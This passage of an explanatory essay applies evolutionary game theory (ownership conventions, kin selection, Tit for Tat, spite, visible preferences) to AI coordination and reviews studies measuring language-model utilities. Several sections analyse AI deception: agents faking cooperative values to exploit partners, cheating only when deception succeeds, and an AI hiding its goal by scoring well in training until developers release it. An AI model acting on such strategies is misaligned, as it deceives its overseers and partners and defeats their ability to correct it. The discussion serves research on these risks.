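Now suppose both animals can see which of them reached the territory first. That animal is the owner, and the other is the intruder. Being first doesn't help in a fight, and each animal is the owner in half of its contests. Under the rule "fight if owner, yield if intruder", an owner plays Hawk and an intruder plays Dove, so two animals that follow the rule never fight. Each gets 50 as an owner and 0 as an intruder, for an average of 25, the same as in a population of Doves.

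A population that follows this rule is stable, unlike a population of Doves. A Hawk gets 50 when it is the owner but averages −25 when it intrudes, because the owner fights back, so its overall average is 12.5, the same as a Dove's. The rule can also spread from small numbers. In a population of half Hawks and half Doves, the first animals to follow it do as well as everyone else, and they do better once they start meeting each other.

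Maynard Smith compared this rule to tossing a coin for the prize. The losing intruder has no reason to fight, because it would lose 25 on average by fighting a determined owner and nothing by yielding. In contrast, the loser still had a reason to fight when AIs considered drawing lots for the universe. The rule depends on the stakes, and would break down if the prize were worth 120, because an intruder would then gain 10 on average by fighting and nothing by yielding.

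The animals need only a difference that both can recognise. They don't have to share goals or see what the other wants. The opposite rule, "fight if intruder, yield if owner", is also stable in this model. *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (Maynard Smith, 1989) describes the general result, that the difference settles the contest by convention, without a fight.

### Waiting contests and tests of strength

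In some contests, two animals display without fighting until one gives up, and both lose time and energy. In this *war of attrition*, no fixed limit on these losses is stable. Suppose the prize is worth 50 and every animal gives up once it has lost 20. Each then wins half the time and averages 25 − 20 = 5. A mutant that waits slightly longer always wins and gets 50 − 20 = 30. But if limits rise above 25, the average payoff falls below zero, and an animal that leaves at once does better.

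Maynard Smith found that the stable strategy is to be equally likely to give up at every moment, however long the contest has lasted. The average limit then equals the value of the prize. Two animals that follow this strategy each gain an average of 25 from the prize and lose an average of 25 by competing, so the contest uses up everything they were competing for. This need not starve them, because winning a meal, for instance, only saves the effort of finding another one.

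An animal in such a contest also has a reason to hide how long it will wait, because an opponent that knew the animal would soon give up could outlast it. Maynard Smith cited a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish that fits both predictions. The contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual winners and losers behaved alike until close to the end. An ownership rule, under which owners persist and intruders leave immediately, would eliminate this waste and bring everyone's average back to 25.

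Most real opponents also differ in strength. Suppose the larger animal wins 80% of fights over the prize of 50. Against an opponent that always fights, the larger animal averages (0.8 × 50) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 and the smaller one averages −70. The larger animal should therefore fight and the smaller one should leave, so if both judge size correctly, neither gets hurt.

If the larger animal wins only 60% of the time, it loses 10 on average by fighting a determined opponent. The rule "fight if smaller, yield if larger" could then be stable once everyone followed it. Maynard Smith and Parker call such rules paradoxical and think them unlikely in nature, partly because a population that starts by ignoring size would tend to evolve towards the sensible rule, "fight if larger, yield if smaller".

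Judging a rival's strength requires evidence that is hard to fake. When two male deer lock antlers and push, the stronger one usually wins, and a weak deer can't fake a strong push. Manes and crests are less reliable because they can make an animal look stronger than it is. Maynard Smith and Parker conclude that serious fights will still happen when contestants have imperfect information about their differences. Fearon reaches a similar conclusion about states, although states choose their actions rather than inheriting them as these animals do.

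### When helping others spreads

These rules reduce the damage from conflict, but they don't explain why an animal would make a sacrifice to help another. Biologists have found several conditions under which such behaviour can spread.

#### Relatives

A gene for helping can spread if the animals that receive the help often carry the same gene. William Hamilton expressed this as a rule. Helping spreads when

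*R* × *B* > *C*,

where *C* is the fitness the helper gives up, *B* is the fitness the recipient gains, and *R* is how closely the two are related. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives a common definition of *R*:

*R* = (*Q* − *Q̄*) / (1 − *Q̄*).

*Q* is the probability that helper and recipient carry identical copies of the gene, and *Q̄* is the same probability for two random members of the population. If *Q* is 0.6 and *Q̄* is 0.2, *R* is 0.5. Natural selection then favors giving up one offspring if the recipient gains more than two offspring as a result.

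In simple cases, the helper behaves as if it valued the relative's fitness at *R* times its own. This resembles partial value sharing, although the rule describes only which behaviour spreads and doesn't require the animal to care about anyone. *R* is negative when the other animal is less similar to the actor than a random member of the population is, so the rule can favour harm as well as help.

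#### Repeated meetings

Unrelated animals can cooperate if they are likely to meet again. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Each round is followed by another with probability *w*. A player using *permanent retaliation* cooperates until its partner defects, then defects forever.

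Two such players each expect 3 / (1 − *w*) in total. A player that defects from the start gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*). Cooperating is at least as good when *w* is at least one half. At one half, the game lasts two rounds on average, and both strategies yield an expected total of 6.

Always defecting is also stable. If *w* is 0.9, a lone retaliator among defectors gets a total of 9, because its partner exploits it in the first round, while defectors get 10 from each other. But two retaliators paired together each get 30, so retaliators do better than defectors once they make up more than about 6% of the population. A small cluster of relatives might reach that share.

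#### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The first tournament had 14 entries plus a program that moved at random, and each pair played 200 rounds. The winner was Tit for Tat, a very short program by Anatol Rapoport that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Axelrod then ran a second tournament with 62 entries, and Tit for Tat won again, although the entrants knew it had won the first.

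Tit for Tat can't outscore its partner in any single match, but it won Axelrod's tournaments because it cooperated with willing programs and lost little to the others. Axelrod also ran a version in which successful programs became more common in each generation, and Tit for Tat became the most common. Researchers now also run evolutionary tournaments between language models.

Later work made the result look less general. Success in a tournament depends on who else enters. Axelrod noted that a more forgiving program, Tit for Two Tats, would have won the first tournament, but when Maynard Smith submitted it to the second, it came 24th.

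Tit for Tat also needs a higher chance of future rounds, *w*, than permanent retaliation does. A partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating scores 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which beats steady cooperation unless *w* is at least two-thirds. Even then, programs that always cooperate do just as well among Tit for Tat players and can slowly replace them, after which defectors can invade. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no strategy without a random element is evolutionarily stable when the game is likely enough to continue.

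Mistakes are a more practical problem. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3, until another mistake ends the cycle or leads them both to defect. In simulations that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1992, Tit for Tat helped cooperation get started, but a version that forgave about a third of defections then replaced it.

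#### Reputation and neighbours

Reputation lets animals cooperate even if the same two never meet twice. Suppose helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 4. An animal that refuses to help avoids losing 1, but the next potential helper will refuse it in turn if it knows about the refusal. If this happens with probability *q*, the animal loses 4*q* on average by refusing, so helping is better when *q* is above 1/4. Cooperation therefore requires that information about past behaviour spreads widely enough and that others act on it.

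Population structure can have a similar effect by making helpers more likely to meet each other. Suppose helpers are paired with a helper 60% of the time, but non-helpers only 20% of the time. With the same costs and benefits, helpers average (0.6 × 4) − 1 = 1.4 and non-helpers average 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Helpers do better because the difference between the two probabilities, 0.4, times the benefit of 4 is greater than the cost of 1. In a fully mixed population, that difference would be zero and helpers would always do worse.

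Offspring that settle near their parents produce this kind of sorting, but they also compete with each other for space. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) analyse a model of territory in which this competition exactly cancels the advantage of living near relatives. Helpers therefore need to live close enough to benefit each other without being each other's main competitors.

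### How harm to others can evolve

Local competition can also reward animals for hurting their neighbours. In evolutionary theory, an act is *spiteful* only if it lowers the lifetime fitness of both the animal that performs it and the target. This definition excludes some acts driven by the spiteful preferences that make bargaining harder, since a person who enjoys hurting a rival may also gain from it later. According to *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, spiteful actions are surprisingly common in humans, but clear examples of evolutionary spite are extraordinarily rare.

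In Hamilton's rule, the benefit *B* is negative when an act does harm, so spite can spread only if relatedness, *R*, is negative too. Hamilton's original account measured relatedness against the whole population, including the animal itself. Because each animal is identical to itself, the others are on average less similar to it than the population as a whole. In a population of *N* animals, their average *R* is −1/(*N* − 1). With five animals, *R* is −1/4, so selection would favor harming another animal at random if the victim lost more than four times what the attacker lost. With 101 animals, the victim would have to lose more than 100 times what the attacker lost.

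Patel and colleagues argue that harm of this kind is selfish. Suppose an animal in a group of five gives up one offspring to destroy eight that the others would have had. If the next generation has a fixed number of places, this frees nine of them. If all five animals' remaining offspring compete equally for those places, the attacker's offspring take 9/5, or 1.8, for a net gain of 0.8. In a group of 100, they would take only 0.09, and the attack would leave the attacker worse off. Patel and colleagues show that owners benefit in the same way in models of animals that hold larger territories than they need. Some biologists had described such animals as spiteful.

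In Andy Gardner and Stuart West's account, the attacker does end up with fewer offspring, but it targets less related animals, which reduces competition for its closer relatives. Suppose an insect larva gives up one offspring to destroy three that an unrelated rival would have had, and its siblings' offspring take all four places. If siblings share the gene for this behaviour with probability one half, the gene loses one copy and gains two, so the behaviour spreads.

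This kind of spite requires some way to tell relatives from others. It also works best when the animals compete locally, because the places the victims lose then go to the attacker's relatives instead of strangers. *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004) concluded that the conditions for spite are less restrictive than biologists had assumed, and that earlier models often included local competition without saying so. Experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* support the role of local competition, since spiteful strains did better when competition was local than when it was global.

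Researchers still dispute whether spite always needs a chosen target. In the model of *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, individuals sacrifice some of their own fitness now to damage the environment for whoever lives there later. They don't distinguish between victims, and the behaviour can evolve even in local populations of 50. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2021) reports another route, in which spite emerges as individuals change both whom they interact with and how they behave.

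### Generosity within groups and war between them

Helping insiders and harming outsiders can also evolve together. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated a population of early human foragers who could inherit two traits. Altruists helped their own group at a loss to themselves, and parochials were hostile to other groups. Only people with both traits, the parochial altruists, fought.

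Within a group, altruism and parochialism were both disadvantages, so selection favoured tolerant people who didn't help. An altruist gave up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, but shared it with all 26 members of the group and got back less than 0.001. When two groups met peacefully, a tolerant person gained 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group, while a parochial person gained nothing.

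The full procedure is in Choi and Bowles (2007), *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*. The simulation started with 20 groups that contained only tolerant non-altruists, and repeated these steps for 50,000 generations:

1. Each group met another. The meeting was more likely to be hostile if either group had many parochials.
2. A hostile meeting could lead to war, with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters. The group with more fighters either won or fought to a draw.
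3. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides died. A losing group also lost some of its other members, and more of them if the two sides were very unequal.
4. Children of the winning group replaced the dead on both sides.
5. People then shared the benefits of altruism within their groups and had children in proportion to their payoffs. A few children had random mutations, and a quarter of each group moved elsewhere.

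For example, suppose fighters make up 50% of one group and 30% of another. A hostile meeting leads to war 20% of the time, and the stronger group wins 60% of those wars. When it does, half of the losing group's remaining members die, and the winners' children take their places.

The population spent most of its time in one of two conditions. In the peaceful one, about 4% of people were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings were hostile. In the warlike one, about two-thirds of people were parochial altruists and about three-quarters of meetings were hostile. The population could switch from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

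Neither parochialism nor altruism did well without the other. Parochials lost the benefits of peace and, without altruists, had nobody to fight for them. Altruists still made sacrifices for their group when there were no parochials, but they had no wars to win. Even when the traits occurred together, a parochial altruist would usually have had more children by giving up either one. The traits still spread because evenly matched groups avoided war. Groups with many fighters therefore mostly fought groups with few, and the gains from winning went largely to other parochial altruists.

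In the warlike condition, war killed a plausible 3.6% of the population in each generation, less than a third of one estimate for early humans based on archaeology and studies of foragers. But larger groups or more migration made both war and parochial altruism less common, because the groups then differed less from each other.

Choi and Bowles show that genes for war could have evolved if they existed, but don't claim to have found any. They add that teaching and experience can redirect or overcome human hostility to outsiders. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) write in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that later researchers heavily criticised the assumptions that tied the model to human genetics, and that most scholars now find the genetic version implausible. A cultural version, in which people's preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations,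 avoids those criticisms.

Other models explain bravery in war without this pairing of traits. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* describes a model by Lehmann and Feldman in which kin selection can lead young men to take risks for their group, even when the group is large and its members are only slightly related on average.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Players in one common laboratory game repeatedly declined to harm outsiders, perhaps because the game didn't make clear that doing so would help their own group. In a study of 176 Japanese students, Mifune (2022), *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression*, tested whether a description stressing this benefit would make players more aggressive, and it didn't.

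Böhm and colleagues studied groups with real rivalries, using a model in which each person gives one weight to the payoff of a member of their own group and another to the payoff of an outsider. In one study, 193 supporters of two rival German football clubs could keep money or spend it in a way that benefited fellow fans and hurt the other side. As the model assumes, people who were more generous to others spent more, and so did those who favoured their own side over the rivals.

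But across five studies with 1,121 people, the bias against outsiders varied depending on which outside group people were dealing with, so it wasn't a single trait. In Choi and Bowles's model, parochials are hostile to every other group, so the model can't explain why people would fight one neighbour and trade with another.

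## Does selection favour agents whose values others can see?

Wei Dai expects AIs to become good at coordinating partly because coordination gives a competitive advantage. In the discussion of Dai's 2019 post on coordination among AIs, Matthew Barnett replied that cooperating doesn't necessarily make an agent more competitive. Barnett argued that organisms that cooperated would keep the resources they now use for fighting, but an organism that took the benefits of cooperation without giving anything up would do even better. Barnett compared this to the evolutionary explanation of aggression, in which a Hawk does well among Doves.

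Dai didn't expect one-sided cooperation to spread either. Dai meant cooperation with some mechanism that makes it mutual, and such a mechanism has to distinguish cooperators from free-riders. That is easiest if agents can see each other's values, but then free-riders have a reason to fake their own.

### A visible conscience

The animals in the earlier models inherit a rule of behaviour, such as "fight if owner". In the *indirect evolutionary approach*, agents inherit preferences and choose whatever action satisfies them best. Selection acts on their *material payoff*, the fitness or resources they end up with, regardless of how satisfied they are. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, trace the approach to Güth and Yaari (1992). Economists have used it to explain why people care about more than their own gain. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish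 learning in repeated games* (2021), for example, people may want to raise the lowest payoff in their group, earn the highest payoff themselves, maximise the total or reduce inequality.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Suppose some agents have a conscience and feel guilt worth −3 when they defect against a cooperator. Guilt affects what they choose but not their material payoff. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 5 − 3 = 2 to them, less than the 3 from cooperating. They still defect against defectors, because 1 is better than 0.

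The economist Robert Frank argued in 1987 that a conscience can be an advantage if others see it and behave differently as a result, even though it stops agents from cheating when cheating would benefit them. If everyone can see who has a conscience, two agents who have one can cooperate for a payoff of 3 each, while selfish agents get 1 whoever they meet, so the conscience spreads.

The advantage of having a conscience disappears if nobody can see who has one. When nearly everyone has a conscience, they expect cooperation and cooperate, and a selfish newcomer gets 5 from each of them. Selfish agents spread until they make up half the population. Beyond that point, an agent with a conscience expects to do better by defecting, even after allowing for guilt. Cooperation then stops, although almost half the agents still have a conscience.

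Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya generalised this contrast in 2007. When agents can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other outcome gives the agents a higher total material payoff. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be one that selfish agents could also reach in equilibrium. Both results assume a large population that mixes at random, so they leave out the effects, described earlier, of meeting relatives or living in a small group.

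### Visible spite

Traits other than a conscience, including hostility, can also benefit an agent when others see them. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, found that in almost every game, an agent benefits from preferences that differ somewhat from its real payoffs, because of how its opponents respond.

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, illustrate this with a game in which two agents each choose a level of activity. An agent that chooses *x* when the other chooses *y* gets

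*x* × (10 + *k* × *y* − *x*).

The 10 is an arbitrary choice. Each agent's activity helps the other if *k* is positive and harms it if *k* is negative. Each agent maximises its own payoff plus *a* times the other's, and each knows the other's *a*. The only evolutionarily stable value of *a* is *k*/(2 − *k*), which is 1/3 (moderate altruism) when *k* is 0.5 and −1/5 (mild spite) when *k* is −0.5.

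| Payoff to each agent | Both selfish | Both have the stable preferences | Best equal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity helps the other (*k* = 0.5) | 44.4 | 46.9 | 50 |
| Activity harms the other (*k* = −0.5) | 16 | 15.6 | 16.7 |

When *k* is −0.5, for example, visible spite gives an agent an advantage. Two selfish agents each choose 4 and get 16. If one of them is visibly spiteful instead, it chooses 4.21, and the other, anticipating this, cuts back to 3.95. The spiteful agent then gets 16.07 and the selfish one gets 15.58. Spite spreads because others cut back in response to it, but once everyone is spiteful, they all do worse than if they were all selfish.

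This seems to contradict the finding that only efficient outcomes are stable when preferences are visible, but these agents care about others to a fixed degree, whoever they meet. Dekel and co-authors allowed every possible preference, including those of agents that treat their own kind differently.

### The secret handshake

In 1990, the economist Arthur Robson described how such agents could take over. In the stag hunt described earlier, suppose everyone hunts hares and gets 3, although two agents that hunted a stag together would get 4 each. Then a few mutants appear that give a signal the others don't notice. They hunt the stag with anyone who gives the signal and hunt hares with everyone else, so they get 4 with each other and 3 with the rest. They spread because they never do worse than the majority and sometimes do better.

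This *secret handshake* needs an unused signal. Heller and Mohlin explain that it can fail if the existing population already uses every signal, or if the population's strategy leads the mutants to take an action that lowers their payoffs.

A handshake can also start cooperation among defectors in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since the mutants get 3 from each other and 1 from everyone else. But then a *mimic* can give the signal and defect, getting 5 from each mutant. In the stag hunt, a mimic would gain nothing, because it would get 3 by hunting hares while its partner waited for the stag, and 4 by joining the stag hunt.

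Suppose cooperators detect a mimic with probability *q* and defect against it, and never mistake each other for mimics. A rare mimic gets 5 when they miss it and 1 when they catch it, for an average of

5(1 − *q*) + *q* = 5 − 4*q*.

Cooperators get 3 from each other, so the mimic fails only if *q* is above one half.

Cooperators must catch mimics more often as the payoff from cheating grows. If a successful cheat got a payoff of 21 instead of 5, cooperators would have to catch mimics more than 90% of the time. A merger of AIs could be closer to this case, because an AI that faked its values might end up with everything the other owned.

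Detection that can keep mimics out of a population of cooperators may still be too weak to remove them once they are common. If *q* is 0.6, a few mimics can't invade. But once mimics make up more than half the population, they do better than the cooperators, who lose too much to the mimics they fail to detect.

### When deception evolves too

In this example, *q* is fixed, but deception and detection can both improve. The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson criticised models of visible preferences for ignoring this. The facial signals that may reveal people's feelings, such as tightened lips or a flash of the eyes, also evolved, and mimicry is common in nature.

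Heller and Mohlin therefore let deception evolve along with preferences. In their model, each agent has a level of cunning, and a higher level reduces its fitness. When two agents of different levels meet, the more cunning one has some chance of deceiving the other. If it succeeds, it sees the other's preferences and can make the other believe anything about what it will do. Otherwise, each sees the other's preferences and they play an equilibrium.

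They find that in nearly all games, only efficient outcomes can be stable. If the agents can punish each other, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain from deviating from it is smaller than the *effective cost of deception*. This is the minimum, across all levels of cunning, of a level's cost divided by its chance of deceiving the least cunning agents.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cheats a cooperator gains 5 − 3 = 2. Suppose the only useful level of cunning lowers its payoff by 1 and works 40% of the time. The agent then gives up 1/0.4 = 2.5 per success, which is more than the 2 it gains, so cooperation is stable. If cunning works 80% of the time, the agent gives up only 1.25 per success and cooperation is no longer stable. The population then has no stable state, because mutual defection can't be stable in this model either.

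The condition doesn't depend on the payoff to a detected cheat. A mutant can cooperate whenever its deception fails and still get 3, so the only deterrent is the payoff it loses by being cunning. Punishing known cheats is therefore weak protection against an agent that cheats only when it knows its deception has worked. If being cunning barely reduced an advanced AI's payoff, even a small temptation to cheat could undermine cooperation.

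Heller and Mohlin stress that much depends on what agents see when neither deceives the other. In their main model, agents of equal cunning always read each other's values correctly. Two equally capable AIs from different developers might instead be unable to read each other's values.

### The price of complicated strategies

An agent can also protect itself by ignoring what others want. In the harmful version of the activity game, if a selfish agent always chooses 4, whoever it meets, a spiteful opponent gets 15.96. That is less than the 16 the opponent could have had by choosing 4 itself, because the selfish agent does not give way to it.

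DiGiovanni and colleagues add such fixed actions to the game and find that altruism and spite are no longer the only stable results. They then suppose that working out the best response to each opponent uses more energy than following a fixed rule. In a single game, even a tiny difference in energy use favours the fixed rule. The population settles on the action that selfish agents would choose in equilibrium, and preferences about others disappear.

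By the same argument, the secret handshake cannot spread. Handshakers need more computation to recognise their own kind and switch between two ways of playing. While they are rare, they almost never meet each other, so the extra computation is a burden that brings almost no benefit.

That protection is weak if many mutants arrive at once. Suppose handshakers make up a share *s* of a population of defectors, and the ability to recognise each other lowers their payoff by 0.01. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they average 1 + 2*s* − 0.01, so they do better than the defectors once they exceed 0.5% of the population. If a developer released thousands of copies of one AI on the same day, the copies might start above that share.

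Complexity has the opposite effect when agents face many kinds of situation. An agent that always gives others the same weight can apply that attitude in every game, whereas an agent with fixed rules has to learn a separate one for each. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated small populations that played two versions of the activity game. When the penalty for each extra rule was large enough, the populations usually settled on a single attitude towards others.

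Agents' attitudes depended on the mix of games. When activity helped in half of the games and did equal harm in the other half, agents became somewhat altruistic. When one game was strongly harmful (*k* = −0.75) and the other only slightly helpful (*k* = 0.05), agents became spiteful even if they played the harmful game only about a tenth of the time.

In these simulations, the penalty for an extra rule was 100 to 200 times the penalty for being able to work out best responses. DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that this may look unrealistic, but argue that an agent develops general reasoning once, whereas it has to learn a new rule for each situation and recognise when to use it.

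### Would competition make AIs readable?

Dai's case for better coordination among AIs is that AI designers, or evolution among AIs, will be able to explore a much wider range of minds than biological evolution could. Dai thinks that some of those minds must be much better at coordinating, and that designers will look for them because of the advantage they offer. Barnett agreed that a wider search would make cooperative minds easier to find, but didn't agree that cooperation must be an advantage.

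Dai used a similar argument against the objection that an AI's goals might be tangled up with the rest of its neural network. Unless this is unavoidable, some AIs will have goals that are easy to separate out and still be nearly as intelligent as the others. These AIs could merge with each other, and their better coordination would let them outcompete the rest.

Selection could plausibly favour AIs whose values others can read, but only if enough of them already exist. Suppose being readable lowers an AI's output by 5 units and a merger would raise it by 20. Readability is then a net gain only if the AI has more than a one-in-four chance of finding a suitable partner, so the first readable AI is at a disadvantage. If designers searched more possible minds, they would also find better imitations of cooperative ones. Whether cooperative minds or convincing imitations are easier to find matters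 at least as much as how many minds designers can search.

*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that when agents can choose their partners, selfish agents can get stuck in inefficient outcomes, but agents that simply maximise the total payoff don't always prevail either. The paper also considers *parochial* agents, which maximise the joint payoff when they meet their own kind. AIs of that type might merge readily with AIs like themselves and treat others less well.

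### Competition that wears away goals

An AI that changes its values to attract partners gives up some of what it originally wanted. Miller and colleagues argue that under extreme competition it might give up almost everything. They describe an environment with four features:

- Many AIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive.
- An AI that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies.
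- All the AIs have the same technology.
- They don't coordinate to limit the competition.

Suppose these AIs meet in random pairs each day and play something like a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which they can cooperate reliably only by showing each other suitable values. Each AI devotes a fraction *p* of its utility function to influencing others and the rest to its original goals. If a higher *p* always brings more resources, an AI with *p* = 0.50 loses to one with 0.51, and so on until *p* is close to 1, at which point an AI that began as a paperclip maximiser would care very little about paperclips.

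Miller and colleagues doubt that this remainder would usually fall to zero, because the AI would probably have used the kind of rule described earlier to protect its original goal. Even a drastic change can satisfy that rule in such an environment, since an AI that is destroyed can't make any paperclips.

The surviving AIs might all end up with nearly the same utility function. Their values would then match without any negotiation, but this wouldn't necessarily bring peace. If each AI valued its own survival, they would still fight over resources, like copies that each want to make the most paperclips themselves. Miller and colleagues add that there may be no single best utility function, since a mix of aggressive and passive AIs could survive, as in the Hawk-Dove game.

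The AIs would all be better off if they agreed on a maximum *p*. Visible values would make the agreement easier to enforce, because others could see a violation. But an AI might break the agreement in a way that only one neighbour could see, and win that neighbour's favour.

The weakest assumption is that more *p* always helps. In the conscience example, any guilt above 2 stops an agent from cheating a cooperator. An agent with guilt of 10 is no more reliable in that game than one with guilt of 3, so it attracts no extra partners. Larger temptations would require more guilt, but the race would stop once an AI could resist the largest temptation it was likely to face. The second condition is also demanding, because an AI with resources to spare could survive a small disadvantage and keep more of its goals.

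An AI might try to avoid the loss by keeping its goals and acting as competitively as everyone else until it is safe. That works only if others judge it by its actions, because if they can see its values, they will know this behaviour is temporary.

### Training that rewards spite

Competition during training could give an AI hostile goals before it meets a rival outside training. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define a spiteful agent as one that, at least in some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. They are particularly concerned about training that scores agents relative to their opponents, a concern Clifton also raises in the account of conflict between AGIs.

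Suppose two agents each have 10 points, and one can give up a point to destroy three of the other's. The attacker would then lead 9 to 7. Training that keeps whichever agent has more points would favour this attack, but training that rewards the number of points itself would discourage it, because the attacker loses a point. Group size also matters, since among ten agents with 10 points each, attacking one rival would leave the attacker behind the other eight.

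Biologists would call the successful attack selfish, because it helps the attacker's type survive. It could still produce spite as Macé and colleagues define it, since "harm the opponent" is a simple goal that earns high scores. But an agent could get the same scores by wanting to win, and might then not want to harm anyone outside a contest.

Macé and colleagues describe three other routes. Visible spite could make others give way, as in the activity game. An AI trained to imitate people might copy those who retaliate even when they gain nothing from it. An AI might also apply something it learned in training too widely. For example, if a group of agents cooperates because each would punish a defector forever, nobody defects and no one is punished, so training doesn't correct the punishment even if it is far too harsh.

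They suggest scoring agents on absolute performance, giving them some reward for helping others, and replacing zero-sum contests. Rivals might make worse offers to a less spiteful AI because they would have less to fear from it. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals may not know what shaped the AI's preferences. That reason would be weaker if AIs became as readable as Dai expects.

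### How AI development differs from evolution

In training, unlike in evolution, developers choose what to reward and can change it when they dislike the result. The indirect approach also assumes that behaviour adapts quickly while preferences change slowly. In training, the same process shapes both, so there may be no period in which agents with fixed preferences learn how to respond to each other.

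An AI may also come to understand its own training. Macé and colleagues consider a case in which early motivations develop into a stable goal, and the AI realises that it can best serve that goal by scoring well until developers release it. From then on, a spiteful AI and a kind one might behave identically in training, so rewards would no longer favour either goal. Developers would have to change the training before the goal became stable, and they would need to predict which early motivations would survive. Alternatively, the order of events may matter little, and the result may depend mainly on the scoring rule and on which goals neural networks learn most easily. Macé and colleagues are not confident that developers could reduce spite in an AI that already had goals they did not intend, but they think some of the measures may take little enough effort to be worth trying.

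The AIs that Miller and colleagues describe differ from animals because they can foresee what competition will reward and rewrite themselves to suit it. An animal can't give itself a conscience, even if one would be useful. AIs that could might reach a cooperative state without waiting for chance mutations, but they could adopt visible spite just as quickly.

Under market selection, an AI spreads when customers buy it or developers copy its design, regardless of what resources the AI itself gains. A company might pay more for an AI that keeps its promises to other firms' AIs, since that would make deals easier, but it would have much less reason to buy one that might merge with a competitor's AI.

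## What do experiments with present AI systems show?

The agents in these theories have clear goals and act on them. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents, don't obviously fit that description. Developers train them to predict text and then to give answers that people prefer, rather than writing a utility function into them. Whatever goals result are spread across billions of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Researchers have tried to measure these goals from the outside, and have tested whether models cooperate in some of the games described earlier.

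### Do language models have utilities?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time. The 500 outcomes they wrote ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked each question with the options in both orders, then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers.

The method gives each outcome an average utility and a variance, because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time. Utilities calculated from some of a model's answers predicted its remaining answers better for more capable models. Those models' preferences were also more consistent. Random answers would produce a cycle (preferring X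 to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, or the reverse) in a quarter of all triples, compared with less than 1% for the largest models.

More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. But their measured utilities predicted their answers to open-ended questions less well. When Mazeika and colleagues asked questions such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility a little over 60% of the time.

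The utilities of different models also grew more alike as the models became more capable, probably because developers train them on much of the same data. This similarity doesn't show that the models have come to share values without negotiating, because many of the outcomes concern the model itself, such as "You receive $500,000." Two models that rate this outcome equally highly each prefer to receive the money themselves, like the copies of the paperclip maker that each want to make the most paperclips. The measure also compares the pattern of two models' utilities and ignores their overall size, so it doesn't provide the common scale that a weighted sum needs.

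#### Do the preferences depend on the wording?

A common criticism of such measurements is that the answers may reflect how the question is asked. For example, Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to choose the option labelled "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". They interpret this as a way for a model to express indifference when it has to pick something. In support, they show that utilities fit the answers much better after averaging over both orders of the options. That interpretation is plausible, but averaging would also make a model that hadn't understood the question appear indifferent.

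The researchers also varied the language, spelling, phrasing and labels, and hid the questions among long software engineering tasks. The utilities stayed very similar. However, they ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI has since replaced.

Larger changes to the prompt can alter the answers drastically. When the researchers told a model to answer as particular American politicians, the utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The researchers reasonably treat these answers as simulations of other people's values. But companies often deploy models with instructions to play a role, so another AI that wanted to merge with such a model would need to know which preferences would govern its behaviour.

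A model's direct statements may not settle the question either. From GPT-4o's choices, the researchers calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If asked directly, the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's. A negotiator would have to decide whether a joint successor should value lives equally, as the model claims to, or use the trade-off calculated from its choices.

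### Can anyone separate a model's goals from the rest of it?

A commenter on Dai's 2019 post objected that even an AI that behaves as if it maximises utility may encode its utility function somewhere in a neural network, in a form that is hard to write down. Dai replied that the AIs wouldn't need to write it down. They could isolate the part of each network that encodes its utility function, then build a successor that maximises a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. They would still need to look inside those parts to bargain over the weights.

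Dai argues that competition would favour AIs whose goals are separable from their other abilities, but this is little help to two AIs whose goals and abilities are already entangled. They could still negotiate a successor by describing what they want it to do, but each would have to rely on the other's description.

Mazeika and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's goals can be read from its internal activity. They recorded this activity while models processed each outcome, and trained a simple formula to predict the outcome's utility from it. In larger models, the formula predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the models' answers.

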